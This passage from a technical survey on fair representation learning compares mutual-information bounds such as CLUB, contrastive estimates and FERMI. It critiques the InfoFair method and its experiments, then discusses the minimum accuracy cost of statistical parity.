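Each nat of information stored in z raises the compression term by one nat. If the information helps the decoder reconstruct the input, the reconstruction error falls. For a test result, the two changes cancel. The decoder already receives the group label s, so storing s in z raises the compression term without reducing the reconstruction error, and training therefore removes it from z.

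Without s, the input decoder would reward group information like any other. If it were otherwise perfect, the bound would equal

I(z;x) + H(x | z) − H(x | s) = H(x) − H(x | s) = I(x;s),

which does not depend on z at all. The penalty would then give the encoder no reason to remove the group.

Moyer and colleagues use handwritten digits to illustrate how the representation and the label give the decoder different information, treating the digit's identity as the attribute to remove. The representation kept stylistic features such as slant and stroke thickness. By giving the input decoder a different label, they could redraw a person's digit as a different digit in roughly the same style, though some styles did not transfer between curved and straight digits.

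### Slack in the reconstruction bound

A poor input decoder can only make this bound too high, whereas a poor attribute decoder makes a representation look fairer than it is. However, even small reconstruction errors can add up to more than the information being bounded. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, an excess error of 0.001 nats per pixel totals 0.78 nats. This exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), the most information that any representation can carry about which of two groups a person belongs to.

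The compression term can be loose as well. Instead of fixing r, Moyer and colleagues average the divergence between the distributions of z for each pair of people, which has a simple formula when the distributions are normal. This average is never below I(z;x), but it can be far above it. If each person's z is normal with variance 1, and the mean is −3 for half the people and 3 for the rest, the average is 9 nats, while I(z;x) is at most 0.69.

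The constant H(x | s) does not affect training, but it is usually unknown. A developer can therefore minimise the bound without knowing its value, but cannot use it to certify a parity gap.

To see how much group information remained, Moyer and colleagues trained new attribute decoders on finished representations. On Adult, with gender as the attribute, they obtained these accuracies:

| Representation | Gender recovered | Income predicted |
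|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Input decoder | 77.6% | 84.2% |

The variational fair autoencoder is an earlier method that penalises differences between the groups' distributions of z. The input decoder matched its accuracy on income and left less information about gender in z, though still a substantial amount. With these group sizes, a decoder that predicts gender correctly 77.6% of the time has a parity gap of at least 0.31 when used as a classifier, and the corresponding figure for the variational fair autoencoder is 0.64. The comparison with the adversarial method is less certain because Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the better results previously published for it. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the results did not clearly separate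 the methods.

### A contrastive estimate instead of reconstruction

Gupta and colleagues keep the decomposition but avoid reconstructing x. An input decoder for complex data needs either a large model or the unrealistic assumption that all features are independent given z and s. They replace it with a matching task. A network f gives a score to each combination of representation, input and group, and training raises the score of a person's own z relative to those of M candidates:

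I(z;x | s) ≥ E ln [ exp f(z,x,s) / ( (1/M) Σⱼ exp f(zⱼ,x,s) ) ].

The candidates z₁ to z_M, including the correct one, are the representations of people in the batch from the same group, so the group label does not help f tell them apart. If some candidates came from the other group, storing the group in z would help f rule them out, and training would encourage this.

This estimate has no unknown constant, so a developer can compute the resulting bound on I(z;s). However, the estimate cannot exceed ln M, which is 3.7 nats with M = 40 candidates. If z carries 10 nats about differences within groups, the bound on I(z;s) is at least 6.3 nats, which is useless for two groups. Compression during training can keep the within-group information low enough to avoid this, but z loses some detail.

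In practice Gupta and colleagues give the contrastive term twice the weight of the compression term, because this produced better combinations of accuracy and parity. With exact values for both terms, the penalty becomes

I(z;x) − 2 I(z;x | s) = I(z;s) − I(z;x | s).

This can be negative even when z reveals the group completely, so it is no longer an upper bound on I(z;s). To apply their theorem about parity gaps, one has to recompute the bound with equal weights. They also change the term that rewards predicting the label so it does not conflict with parity. With equal weights, the contrastive version reached lower parity gaps on Adult than a version with reconstruction.

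### CLUB

The contrastive log-ratio upper bound, CLUB, uses an attribute decoder but compares real pairs with mismatched ones:

I(ŷ;s) ≤ E[ln P(s | ŷ)] − E′[ln P(s | ŷ)],

where E′ again averages over mismatched pairs. With a trained decoder q in place of P, this is the penalty that FairLLaVA applies to hidden states.

Cheng and colleagues prove the inequality for the true P(s | ŷ). The slack is the KL divergence in reverse, from independence to the actual joint distribution:

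KL( P(ŷ)P(s) ‖ P(ŷ,s) ).

In the running example, the CLUB bound is 0.041 nats, about twice the true mutual information. The ratio is usually about two when dependence is weak, but it can be much larger when an outcome is absent from one group. In the earlier example with invitation rates of 2% and zero, the bound is infinite.

The true P(s | ŷ) is usually unknown for a score or a representation, and a trained q does not always give an upper bound. The error is

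CLUB with q − I(ŷ;s) = KL( P(ŷ)P(s) ‖ P(ŷ)q(s | ŷ) ) − KL( P(ŷ,s) ‖ P(ŷ)q(s | ŷ) ).

The result is an upper bound exactly when the decoder's joint distribution is at least as close, in these divergences, to the actual joint distribution as it is to independence. In the running example it depends on the decoder's confidence in the likelier group:

| Probability given to the likelier group | CLUB (nats) | At least 0.0201? |
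|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | No |
| 0.54 | 0.016 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.041 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.085 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.220 | Yes |

The bound is loose if the decoder is overconfident and invalid if it is underconfident. The second problem matters early in training, when the decoder cannot yet predict the group and CLUB values are near zero.

Cheng and colleagues also show that if q's average divergence from the true conditional distribution is at most ε, CLUB is either an upper bound on the mutual information or within ε of it. This is reassuring for ordinary estimation, but for parity ε would have to be as small as the allowance for decoder error in Song and colleagues' bound, and it is just as hard to verify.

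Their training procedure alternates between updating q and updating the main model, as adversarial debiasing does. To save time, it can draw one mismatched partner per person instead of using every pair in the batch. With only a few groups, neither the draw nor the full set of pairs is necessary, because the second average can be computed directly from the group shares. In simulations with 20-dimensional variables, CLUB had the lowest mean squared error of the estimators tested. The true mutual information in those simulations was between 2 and 10 nats, far above the range that matters for parity.

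### CLUB and a visual dictionary

*FairEnc*, a 2026 glaucoma model, allows a direct comparison of CLUB with a simpler estimate. Its standard version learns a dictionary of 64 vectors and describes each image's features by 64 weights, which sum to 1 and are larger for dictionary vectors closer to the features. Averaging the weights within each group gives a table like the soft counts for decisions, and the usual formula then gives the mutual information from this table.

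The comparison used a public dataset of 10,000 retinal images with clinical notes. The fairness figures are averages over race, gender, ethnicity and language, with standard deviations from three training runs:

| Measure | CLUB | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap (points) | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Gap in error rates (points) | 11.8 ± 6.5 | 8.7 ± 2.4 |
| AUC (%) | 73.1 ± 1.2 | 74.0 ± 3.0 |

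The dictionary did better on all three measures, but the difference in parity gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The result is also sensitive to the settings. Halving the weight of the dictionary penalty raised the average parity gap to 10.7 points, a bigger change than switching to CLUB made.

*FairEnc* argues for CLUB on the grounds that minimising a lower bound guarantees nothing, but the dictionary estimate is itself a lower bound, apart from sampling error. An image's dictionary weights are computed from its features, so by the data processing inequality an entry chosen at random according to those weights cannot reveal more about the group than the features do. The estimate therefore does not penalise group information that the 64 weights fail to capture. The experiment suggests that a stable lower bound can work at least as well in training as a trained CLUB estimate,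 which may not be an upper bound either.

### Exponential Rényi mutual information

For decisions, the mutual information is easy to compute from a large sample, but small batches distort both its value and its gradient. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, replace it with a quantity that avoids this problem, exponential Rényi mutual information:

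D(ŷ;s) = Σ P(ŷ,s)² / [P(ŷ)P(s)] − 1.

This is the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution P(ŷ,s) and the product of its marginals, P(ŷ)P(s). Let t be the ratio P(ŷ,s) / [P(ŷ)P(s)]. The ordinary mutual information is the average of ln t, and D is the average of t − 1. Since ln t never exceeds t − 1, D is an upper bound on the mutual information, and it is zero exactly when parity holds. In the running example, t is 1.2 for 60% of people and 0.8 for the rest, so D = 0.72 + 0.32 − 1 = 0.04.

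For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, D is the squared correlation between them. If p is the overall rate of positive decisions and π the share of one group, then

D = gap² · π(1 − π) / [p(1 − p)].

This converts D into the exact parity gap, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper bound. In the example with invitation rates of 2% and zero, it gives 0.02, while the bound from Pinsker's inequality is 0.12.

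The practical advantage is that D can be written as the maximum of an average over individual people. Lowy and colleagues introduce a matrix W with one entry for each combination of group and prediction. Each person contributes

ψ = 2 Σ_y P(y | x) W(s,y) / √P(s) − Σ_y P(y | x) Σ_g W(g,y)² − 1,

where y runs over the predictions and g over the groups. The highest average of ψ that any W can achieve is D. Because the average has one term per person, a random batch of any size gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient for the current W. The group shares P(s) come from the whole training set and need computing only once.

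The best W(g,y) is the share of group g among people with prediction y, divided by √P(g). W is therefore an attribute decoder in the form of a small table, and training is again a game in which the penalty can be too low if W is not updated fast enough. For example, if W has the entries that are correct at parity, the penalty is zero even when the groups' rates are 60% and 40%. The game is easier than one with a neural network as the decoder, because the average is a quadratic function of W with a single peak.

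This structure lets Lowy and colleagues prove that their algorithm, FERMI, converges with any batch size, even a single person. The proof requires that the loss and model are smooth, that the data include at least one member of every group, and that the average probability of each possible prediction stays above some fixed positive level. The number of gradient evaluations grows at most in proportion to 1/ε⁵, where ε is the size of gradient that counts as converged. Without the condition on the average probabilities, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁸. Another theorem covers the population instead of the training sample, if the sample is large enough and the algorithm uses each person only once.

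Convergence here means reaching a point where the gradient is small, which need not be the best solution or a fair one. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), a version for data whose distribution may shift, bounds D at the best solution. A classifier that ignores its input has D = 0. If its loss is B, the minimum of the penalised objective is at most B, so the best solution has D no greater than B/λ. With a constant score of 0.5, B is 0.693. For two equal groups, a penalty weight λ of about 70 therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 at the best solution. Most classifiers would need a far smaller weight. The bound is loose because the argument makes no use of how well the model can predict.

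Because ψ uses the model's scores, these guarantees, like soft counts, do not cover thresholded decisions.

Lowy and colleagues tested FERMI with logistic regression on Adult. With batches of four people, it achieved almost the same combinations of accuracy and parity as with the whole training set. With batches of one, the competing methods did no better than randomly replacing some predictions with the most common label. FERMI also performed almost as well when they deleted 90% of the gender labels at random, leaving about 3,000. That test does not cover the more likely case where some groups withhold their labels more often than others. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) uses the same max form to train on small batches and adds noise to protect individuals' data.

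### The bounds compared

For the methods designed for representations, the values below treat the decision in the running example as z.

| Method | Direction | Extra model to train | Condition for validity | Running example (true value 0.020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute decoder | Lower | Attribute decoder | Any decoder, tested on new people | 0.020 at best |
| Reference distribution for predictions | Upper | None | Any r | 0.020 with r = 50/50, 0.107 with r = 30/70 |
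| Reference distribution through I(z;x,s) | Upper | None | Known distribution of z for each person | 0.693 at best |
| Input decoder | Upper, with an unknown constant | Input decoder | z depends on s only through x | 0.020 at best |
| Contrastive estimate | Upper | Scoring network | As above, with equal weights on both terms | 0.020 at best |
| CLUB, true P(s given ŷ) | Upper | None | Known P(s given ŷ) | 0.041 |
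| CLUB, trained q | Upper or neither | Attribute decoder | q at least as close to the actual joint distribution as to independence | 0.041 with the best q, 0 with a constant q |
| Exponential Rényi mutual information | Upper | Matrix W | W at its best value | 0.040 |

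## InfoFair: a decoder corrected by a density ratio

Kang and colleagues designed InfoFair, a training method for several sensitive attributes at once, to avoid choosing between a lower and an upper bound on the mutual information. It uses an attribute decoder, as adversarial debiasing does, and adds an estimate of the decoder's error, so that the sum should equal the mutual information however poor the decoder is. The formula is exact, but their estimate of the error can correct only one kind of mistake, and their published training procedure does not fit that estimate in the way the formula requires.

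### An identity that holds for any decoder

Let ỹ stand for whatever the model produces for a person: a decision, a score or a hidden vector. The Barber-Agakov derivation splits the mutual information into a decoder's lower bound, H(s) + E[ln q(s | ỹ)], and a shortfall, the average of ln [p(s | ỹ)/q(s | ỹ)], where p is the true distribution. Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by p(ỹ) turns the numerator into the joint distribution, which gives

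I(ỹ;s) = H(s) + E[ln q(s | ỹ)] + E[ ln p(ỹ,s) / (p(ỹ) q(s | ỹ)) ].

Since q appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, it cancels. The identity therefore holds for any decoder that gives a positive probability to every group that occurs.

In the running example, a constant decoder gives each group a probability of 0.5 whatever the decision, so its lower bound is zero. The ratio in the third term is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the 60% of applicants who belong to the group that is more likely given their decision, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the rest. Its average logarithm is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 nats, which is the whole mutual information.

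An exact third term would stop the classifier from lowering the penalty by exploiting a poor decoder, which is the main problem with adversarial training. But the term contains the ratio p(s | ỹ)/q(s | ỹ), and multiplying that ratio by the decoder q gives the perfect decoder, p(s | ỹ). Estimating the ratio is therefore as hard as learning the best decoder.

### The four modules

InfoFair consists of four trainable parts:

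1. The feature extractor computes ỹ from a person's data, which may include the sensitive attributes.
2. The target predictor predicts the label y from ỹ and supplies the ordinary loss.
3. The sensitive feature predictor is the attribute decoder. With several attributes, it treats each combination, such as black women, as one group.
4. The density ratio estimator compares a person's real pair (ỹ,s) with a reconstructed pair (ỹ,s̃), in which s̃ is a group drawn at random from the decoder's probabilities.

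Because a random draw has no gradient, InfoFair applies the Gumbel-softmax to the decoder's output. In *MULTIFAIR*, an earlier version of the same work, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) started the temperature at 1, halved it every 50 epochs (passes through the data) and trained for at most 100 epochs. At these temperatures s̃ is often a blend of several groups, whereas each sample that Zheng and Li obtain at 0.1 represents almost entirely one group.

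The fourth module relies on a standard way of estimating a ratio of two densities without knowing either. Mix real and reconstructed pairs in equal numbers and train a classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given pair is real are

Pr(real | ỹ,s) / Pr(reconstructed | ỹ,s) = p(ỹ,s) / (p(ỹ) q(s | ỹ)).

With the constant decoder in the running example, invited members of group A make up 30% of real pairs and 25% of reconstructed ones. The odds that such a pair is real are 30 to 25, or 1.2, which agrees with the identity.

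### Why the estimator misses the dependence

For this classifier Kang and colleagues use logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the ratio a sum of two separate parts:

ln ratio ≈ w₁·ỹ + w₂·s.

One part depends on the model's output and the other on the group, so their sum cannot represent an association between particular outputs and particular groups. In the running example, that association is all there is to represent. The correct log-ratio is ln 1.2 for invited members of A and rejected members of B, and ln 0.8 for the other two combinations. If the log-ratio were a sum of separate parts, the first two values would have the same total as the last two, but the totals are 0.36 and −0.45.

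The best-fitting logistic regression then has every weight equal to zero. Half of the real pairs contain an invitation and half contain a member of group A, and the same is true of the reconstructed pairs. A classifier that weighs the two facts separately cannot distinguish real pairs from reconstructed ones, so it gives every pair even odds and the estimated correction is ln 1 = 0. InfoFair's estimate of the mutual information is also zero, although the true value is 0.020 nats. The estimate would be zero even if the employer invited everyone in group A and nobody in group B, in which case the true value would be ln 2 nats.

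Other decoders do no better. The table shows the running example with decoders that each give the likelier group a different probability. The classifier is fitted perfectly in each case.

| Probability given to the likelier group | First two terms | Correct third term | Third term from logistic regression | Estimated total (true value 0.020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.074 | 2.094 | 0 | −2.074 |
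| 0.4 | −0.061 | 0.081 | 0 | −0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | −0.291 | 0.311 | 0 | −0.291 |

In general, a real pair and its reconstruction share the same ỹ, so on average they can differ only in how often each group appears. If the decoder's average probabilities match the true group shares, the fitted weights are zero and so is the correction, even if the decoder predicts individuals' groups poorly. Ordinary decoder training produces this match almost automatically, because a decoder that overpredicts a group can reduce its loss by lowering that group's probability for everyone.

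Logistic regression can correct a decoder that gets the overall group shares wrong. Suppose 90% of people belong to one group, ỹ is independent of group membership, and the decoder assigns everyone a 0.9 probability of being in the minority. The first two terms then sum to −1.76 nats. The correct log-ratio depends only on the group, so logistic regression can represent it, and the third term brings the total back to zero.

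The identity in the paper is thus exact, but the estimate that replaces it usually reduces to the Barber-Agakov lower bound. Adding a weight for each combination of output and group would fix the estimate in the two-by-two case. For a hidden vector, the classifier would need to be a more flexible network, and the estimate would again depend on how well that network was trained.

Kang and colleagues also average the log-ratio over both real and reconstructed pairs, whereas the identity averages it over real pairs only. This would give the wrong estimate even with a perfect classifier. With the constant decoder in the running example, the correct log-ratio averages 0.0201 over real pairs and −0.0204 over reconstructed ones, so the combined average is close to zero instead of 0.0201.

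### What the training procedure minimises

Without an exact correction, the decoder and the feature extractor need opposite objectives, as in adversarial debiasing. The pseudocode in *MULTIFAIR* uses a single objective for both. It adds the ordinary loss, the penalty weight times ln q(s | ỹ) and the weighted density-ratio term, then updates every learnable parameter to reduce the sum.

A decoder trained in this way learns to predict the attribute wrongly. In the running example, it moves towards the first row of the table, giving a probability near zero to the more likely group. The penalty can fall without limit while the classifier's decisions stay the same. Kang and colleagues do not suggest a different intention in the final paper, where they describe the decoder's goal as reducing the accuracy with which the attribute can be predicted. In their conference slides, they write the problem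 as a minimisation over the model's parameters, w₁ and w₂, and do not list the decoder's weights separately.

Worse, the single objective can reward the extractor for revealing the group, because the decoder can assign a low probability to everyone's true group only if ỹ contains information about the group. Suppose there are two equal groups and the decoder's probabilities must stay between 1% and 99%. If ỹ contains no information about the group, the average of ln q can fall only to −2.3. If ỹ identifies the group exactly, the decoder can give every person's true group a probability of 1%, and the average falls to −4.6.

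The same problem affects the ratio estimator. To learn the odds that a pair is real, w₁ and w₂ must be trained on the labels "real" and "reconstructed", but the pseudocode contains no classification loss. It updates the two weight vectors to make w₁·ỹ + w₂·s as low as possible. Growing the weights in the right direction lowers this sum whether or not the groups differ, and only weight decay and early stopping limit that growth.

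This term also does little to make the extractor treat the groups alike. The average of w₁·ỹ depends only on the average of ỹ over the whole population. In the running example, the overall invitation rate is 50% whether the groups' rates are 60% and 40% or equal, so this part of the penalty is the same in both cases. The part that contains s is constant, so only the reconstructed group s̃ links the term to group membership, and only through the decoder's average predictions.

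A procedure that followed the identity would take three separate steps for each batch: train the decoder to predict s, train the ratio classifier to distinguish real from reconstructed pairs, and then update the extractor and the target predictor with the decoder and ratio classifier held fixed. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they tested a different procedure.

### A hidden vector in place of the decision

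Kang and colleagues define fairness for the model's outcome ỹ, and their lemma about parity reads most naturally as a statement about decisions. In their experiments, however, ỹ is a hidden layer of 32 numbers, and a further layer predicts the label from it. InfoFair therefore applies its penalty to a representation, which is a stricter requirement than parity of one classifier's decisions.

InfoFair also has a problem that Cerrato and colleagues identified for noiseless encoders in general. The extractor adds no noise, and in the *MULTIFAIR* experiments it receives the sensitive attributes as inputs. Unless it maps people from different groups to the same 32 numbers, ỹ still determines the group, so I(ỹ;s) equals H(s) whatever the weights are. An exact penalty would then be constant and would provide no training signal. Any useful signal comes from the decoder's inability to extract all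 the information in the layer.

InfoFair could have used soft counts of the decisions, which need neither a decoder nor a density ratio. Monnier and colleagues later took this approach and tested it on Adult and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

### Results on three datasets

The experiments cover three binary prediction tasks. COMPAS holds records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Adult has 45,222 people after incomplete records are removed. The Dutch Census data describe 60,420 people, and the task is to predict who has a prestigious occupation. On each dataset, Kang and colleagues tried to reduce disparities by sex, by a second attribute with more than two values, and by the two jointly. They set the penalty weight to 0.1 throughout and used five random seeds.

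"Imparity" is their name for the absolute difference in prediction rates, averaged over all pairs of groups. With two groups, it is the parity gap. Micro F1 equals accuracy here because each person has exactly one label.

| Dataset and attribute | Micro F1, before and after | Imparity, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 0.972, 0.924 | 0.050, 0.038 | 23.2% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.972, 0.815 | 0.181, 0.179 | 1.0% |
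| COMPAS, sex and race | 0.972, 0.877 | 0.234, 0.231 | 1.4% |
| Adult, sex | 0.830, 0.816 | 0.066, 0.047 | 29.2% |
| Adult, race | 0.830, 0.810 | 0.062, 0.042 | 32.1% |
| Adult, sex and race | 0.830, 0.818 | 0.083, 0.082 | 1.5% |
| Dutch Census, sex | 0.832, 0.817 | 0.119, 0.068 | 43.1% |
| Dutch Census, marital status | 0.832, 0.815 | 0.079, 0.077 | 2.0% |
| Dutch Census, sex and marital status | 0.832, 0.819 | 0.172, 0.128 | 25.7% |

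InfoFair lowered the average disparity in all nine settings, but by 2% or less in four of them. Two of those four concern joint attributes, the case for which Kang and colleagues developed the method. On COMPAS by race, the share of wrong predictions rose from 2.8% to 18.5%, while imparity fell by 0.002. The 80/20 split in *MULTIFAIR* leaves about 1,200 people in the COMPAS test set. Even if they formed two equal groups, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.03 from sampling alone. The published table gives no spread across the five seeds.

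The improvements on Adult are less impressive than they look, because InfoFair also predicted high incomes less often. About 25.7% of the people in the test data have high incomes, since a competing method that predicted a high income for everyone had that accuracy. This share and the micro and macro F1 scores together determine how often each model predicted a high income. (Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two labels.) The ordinary model did so for about 21% of people, and InfoFair trained for parity by sex did so for about 16%. If the rates for men and women had both fallen in that proportion, the gap between them would have shrunk by 24%, and it actually shrank by 29%. For race, the rate of high-income predictions fell by about 45% but imparity fell by only 32%, so the disparities grew relative to the rate.

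On the Dutch data by sex, the same calculation is less precise but suggests that positive predictions fell by roughly a sixth, so most of the 43% reduction must have come from the two groups' rates moving closer together.

The pressure probably did not come from dependence between the decision and the group either. A gap of 0.066 on Adult corresponds to about 0.003 nats of mutual information. At a penalty weight of 0.1, removing all of it would improve the objective only if cross-entropy rose by less than 0.0003 nats. The penalty on the hidden layer evidently had a much stronger effect.

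### The competing methods

Kang and colleagues compared InfoFair with seven other methods and concluded that it gives the best balance between fairness and accuracy in most cases. For each fairness method, they chose the model with the least bias on validation data; for the ordinary model, they chose the one with the highest F1. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has no bias, so the least-bias rule selects it whenever it is available.

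Three competing methods predicted the same label for everyone in every setting they were tested in. Adversarial debiasing and Learning Fair Representations, which describes people by their similarity to a set of prototypes, always predicted the negative label. A method that limits the covariance between the attribute and the distance from the decision boundary always predicted the positive label. On Adult, the first two had a micro F1 of 0.743 and the third 0.257, all with zero imparity.

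The selection rule does not fully explain the collapse of adversarial debiasing. *MULTIFAIR* selected the model with the highest F1, and the adversarial method still scored only 0.750 on Adult and 0.575 on COMPAS. Kang and colleagues wrote their own implementation, using InfoFair's architecture and learning rate. Zhang and colleagues' own version lost little accuracy on Adult, although it aimed for equal error rates, so the collapse probably reflects poor settings more than a limit of the approach.

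*MULTIFAIR* also shows how much InfoFair's own results depend on the rule for choosing models. When models were chosen for F1, the reduction on Adult by sex was 7% instead of 29%, and micro F1 was 0.822 instead of 0.816. For sex and race jointly, the reduction was 7% instead of 1.5%.

The remaining four competitors gave more informative results on Adult and the Dutch data:

| Setting and method | Micro F1 | Imparity |
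|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex: InfoFair | 0.816 | 0.047 |
| Adult, sex: Disparate Impact | 0.823 | 0.053 |
| Adult, sex: GerryFair | 0.833 | 0.056 |
| Adult, sex and race: InfoFair | 0.818 | 0.082 |
| Adult, sex and race: Generalized Demographic Parity | 0.824 | 0.075 |
| Adult, sex and race: GerryFair | 0.797 | 0.215 |
| Dutch Census, sex and marital status: InfoFair | 0.819 | 0.128 |
| Dutch Census, sex and marital status: GerryFair | 0.826 | 0.125 |

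Disparate Impact alters the input data to make the groups' distributions more alike. GerryFair is Kearns and colleagues' method for preventing fairness gerrymandering, and Generalized Demographic Parity extends the parity gap to continuous attributes. Among the methods that still made useful predictions, InfoFair had the smallest gap by sex and the lowest accuracy. At least one competitor beat it on both accuracy and disparity in three of the nine settings, namely the two joint settings in the table and marital status in the Dutch data. But GerryFair more than doubled the joint disparity on Adult.

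These baselines were not hard to beat. In *MULTIFAIR*, Kang and colleagues set the strength of Disparate Impact by analogy with their own penalty weight of 0.1, so it moved the data only about 9% of the way to full repair. They ran GerryFair for at most ten iterations. A fair comparison would vary the strength of every method and compare disparities at equal accuracy.

### The COMPAS baseline

An accuracy of 97.2% in predicting reoffending is implausible. According to the slides, the COMPAS tool wrongly labelled, depending on race, 23.5% to 44.9% of people who did not reoffend as high risk and 28.0% to 47.4% of those who did reoffend as low risk.

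The likely cause is leakage, meaning that the inputs contained the answer. The public COMPAS file includes fields recorded after the risk assessment. One of them records whether the person reoffended at any time, which almost duplicates the two-year label. *MULTIFAIR* lists the fields that Kang and colleagues removed: duplicates, dates, case numbers and descriptions of charges. The list does not include later outcomes.

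Leakage would also explain why the four competitors that did not collapse on this dataset left accuracy and imparity unchanged in every setting they could handle. If the inputs reveal the outcome, a model's prediction rates follow the recorded reoffending rates, and it can reduce the disparity only by replacing correct predictions with wrong ones. InfoFair's loss of 16 points of accuracy when race was the sensitive attribute is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy parity would take from a tool that has to predict an unknown future. The claim that InfoFair alone reduced bias in every setting also depends on this dataset, where two of its three reductions were below 1.5%.

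### The ablation and the "wrong group"

Kang and colleagues tested what the ratio estimator adds by training two reduced versions, one without the estimator and one without the decoder's term. The full objective reduced imparity more than either in most settings. This is some evidence that the estimator's term helps in practice, but it does not establish that the term corrects the decoder. A term that only disturbs training can also narrow the gap between groups by making the model predict fewer positives, as happened on Adult.

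They discuss two exceptions, race on COMPAS and marital status in the Dutch data, where the group sizes are more unequal and the decoder alone may give lower imparity. Their explanation is that the extractor shifts people's representations towards a wrong group, which makes the decoder's guesses worse even though the representation still depends on the true group. The ratio estimator is supposed to prevent this by keeping the reconstructed pairs similar to the real ones.

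The failure that Kang and colleagues describe is real and occurs in the running example when the two groups' invitation rates swap while the decoder stays fixed. But the decoder still predicts each group half the time, so logistic regression finds no difference between real and reconstructed pairs and adds no correction. The ratio term could help when the shift changes how often the decoder predicts each group, which is more likely with unequal group sizes. One could test whether it helped by training a new decoder on the finished hidden vectors, as Elazar and Goldberg did for text, and comparing the results with and without the ratio term. Kang and colleagues compared only the models' predictions.

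## Why parity costs accuracy

If the share of positive labels differs between groups, a classifier that predicts every label correctly violates statistical parity. Suppose recruiters judged 60% of group A and 40% of group B suitable. A perfect classifier invites the groups at those rates, as in the running example, so its parity gap is 0.2. Any classifier with a smaller gap must misclassify some people, however it was trained.

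### The minimum error

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove how large the errors must be. Within a group, the rate of positive predictions can differ from the rate of positive labels only through people whose prediction is wrong, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. One can get from group A's label rate to group B's in three steps: to A's prediction rate, then to B's prediction rate, then to B's label rate. The steps are at most A's error rate, the parity gap and B's error rate. Therefore

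error in A + error in B ≥ |P(y = 1 | A) − P(y = 1 | B)| − gap.

If 60% of one group and 40% of the other have positive labels, the two groups' error rates under exact parity sum to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

In the Adult data that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a difference of 0.197. Men make up 67.3% of the people and women 32.7%. Under exact parity, the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 0.197. The overall error is lowest, at 0.327 × 0.197 = 6.4%, when all the mistakes are about women, the smaller group. A classifier with access to everyone's true income could achieve this by wrongly predicting a high income for an extra 19.7% of women. Lowering the rate of high-income predictions for men to match the women's rate would instead give an overall error of 13.3%.

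Pinsker's inequality limits the gap for a given amount of mutual information, so it also gives a minimum error:

error in A + error in B ≥ |P(y = 1 | A) − P(y = 1 | B)| − √[ I(ŷ;s) / (2π(1 − π)) ].

The inequality still holds with I(z;s) in place of I(ŷ;s), by the data processing inequality. For Adult it gives:

| Mutual information (nats) | Sum of the two error rates, at least | Overall error, at least |
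|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 | 6.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.149 | 4.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.090 | 3.0% |
| 0.010 | 0.046 | 1.5% |

Allowing the first 0.001 nats of mutual information lowers the minimum error by about a quarter, because the permitted parity gap grows with the square root of the mutual information. Removing the last traces of dependence can therefore reduce accuracy more than an equal reduction in mutual information earlier in training. The minimum error reaches zero at 0.017 nats, although a perfect classifier on Adult would have 0.025 nats, because Pinsker's inequality is not tight here.

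### Uncertain labels make parity cheaper

These minimums apply to the total error, and real classifiers make many mistakes even without a fairness penalty. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary neural network misclassified 15.7% of people in the Adult test set and had a parity gap of 0.189. Adding an adversary reduced the gap to 0.032 and raised the error only to 16.6%.

The increase in error was small because many of the original predictions were almost as likely to be wrong as right. If someone has a 45% chance of a high income, predicting a low income is wrong 45% of the time and predicting a high one is wrong 55%. Switching the prediction adds 0.1 errors on average, whereas switching a correct prediction about a certain label adds a whole error. To narrow the gap by 0.157, the second network's predictions must have differed from the first's for at least 5.1% of people. The error rose by 0.9 percentage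 points, so each changed prediction added at most about 0.18 errors on average.

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives the exact minimum error under parity when labels are uncertain, for any number of groups and classes. This minimum is the solution of a Wasserstein-barycentre problem, which finds the common distribution that all the groups' distributions can be moved to with the least total added error. The result covers classifiers that know each person's group, s, and may randomise, so a classifier without access to s may have to make more errors.

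### When there need be no cost

When the groups have equal label rates, the minimum error is zero, but parity can still reduce accuracy if one group's labels are harder to predict. Suppose 30% of each group is suitable, and the inputs identify the suitable members of group A perfectly but reveal nothing about group B. The most accurate classifier invites 30% of A and nobody from B. The most accurate way to achieve parity is to invite 30% of B at random, which raises the error in B from 30% to 42%.

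Better data on group B would remove this cost. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that an extra input makes a group's positive and negative labels easier to separate exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing inputs lack. But better data cannot remove the cost that comes from unequal label rates, because as a classifier approaches perfect accuracy, its parity gap approaches the difference in those rates.

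A model can also gain parity without losing accuracy if it was worse than it needed to be. For example, an overfitted model may rely on postcode, which predicted suitability in the training sample by chance and differs between groups. Removing its influence can improve both accuracy and parity. Gaining parity requires losing accuracy only on the frontier, where no available model is better on one measure without being worse on the other. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) derives limits on the combinations of accuracy and independence that any representation can achieve. These limits are exact for predicting numbers but not for classification. The paper uses them to show that some existing training methods fall short of the frontier.

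### The label can work against the penalty

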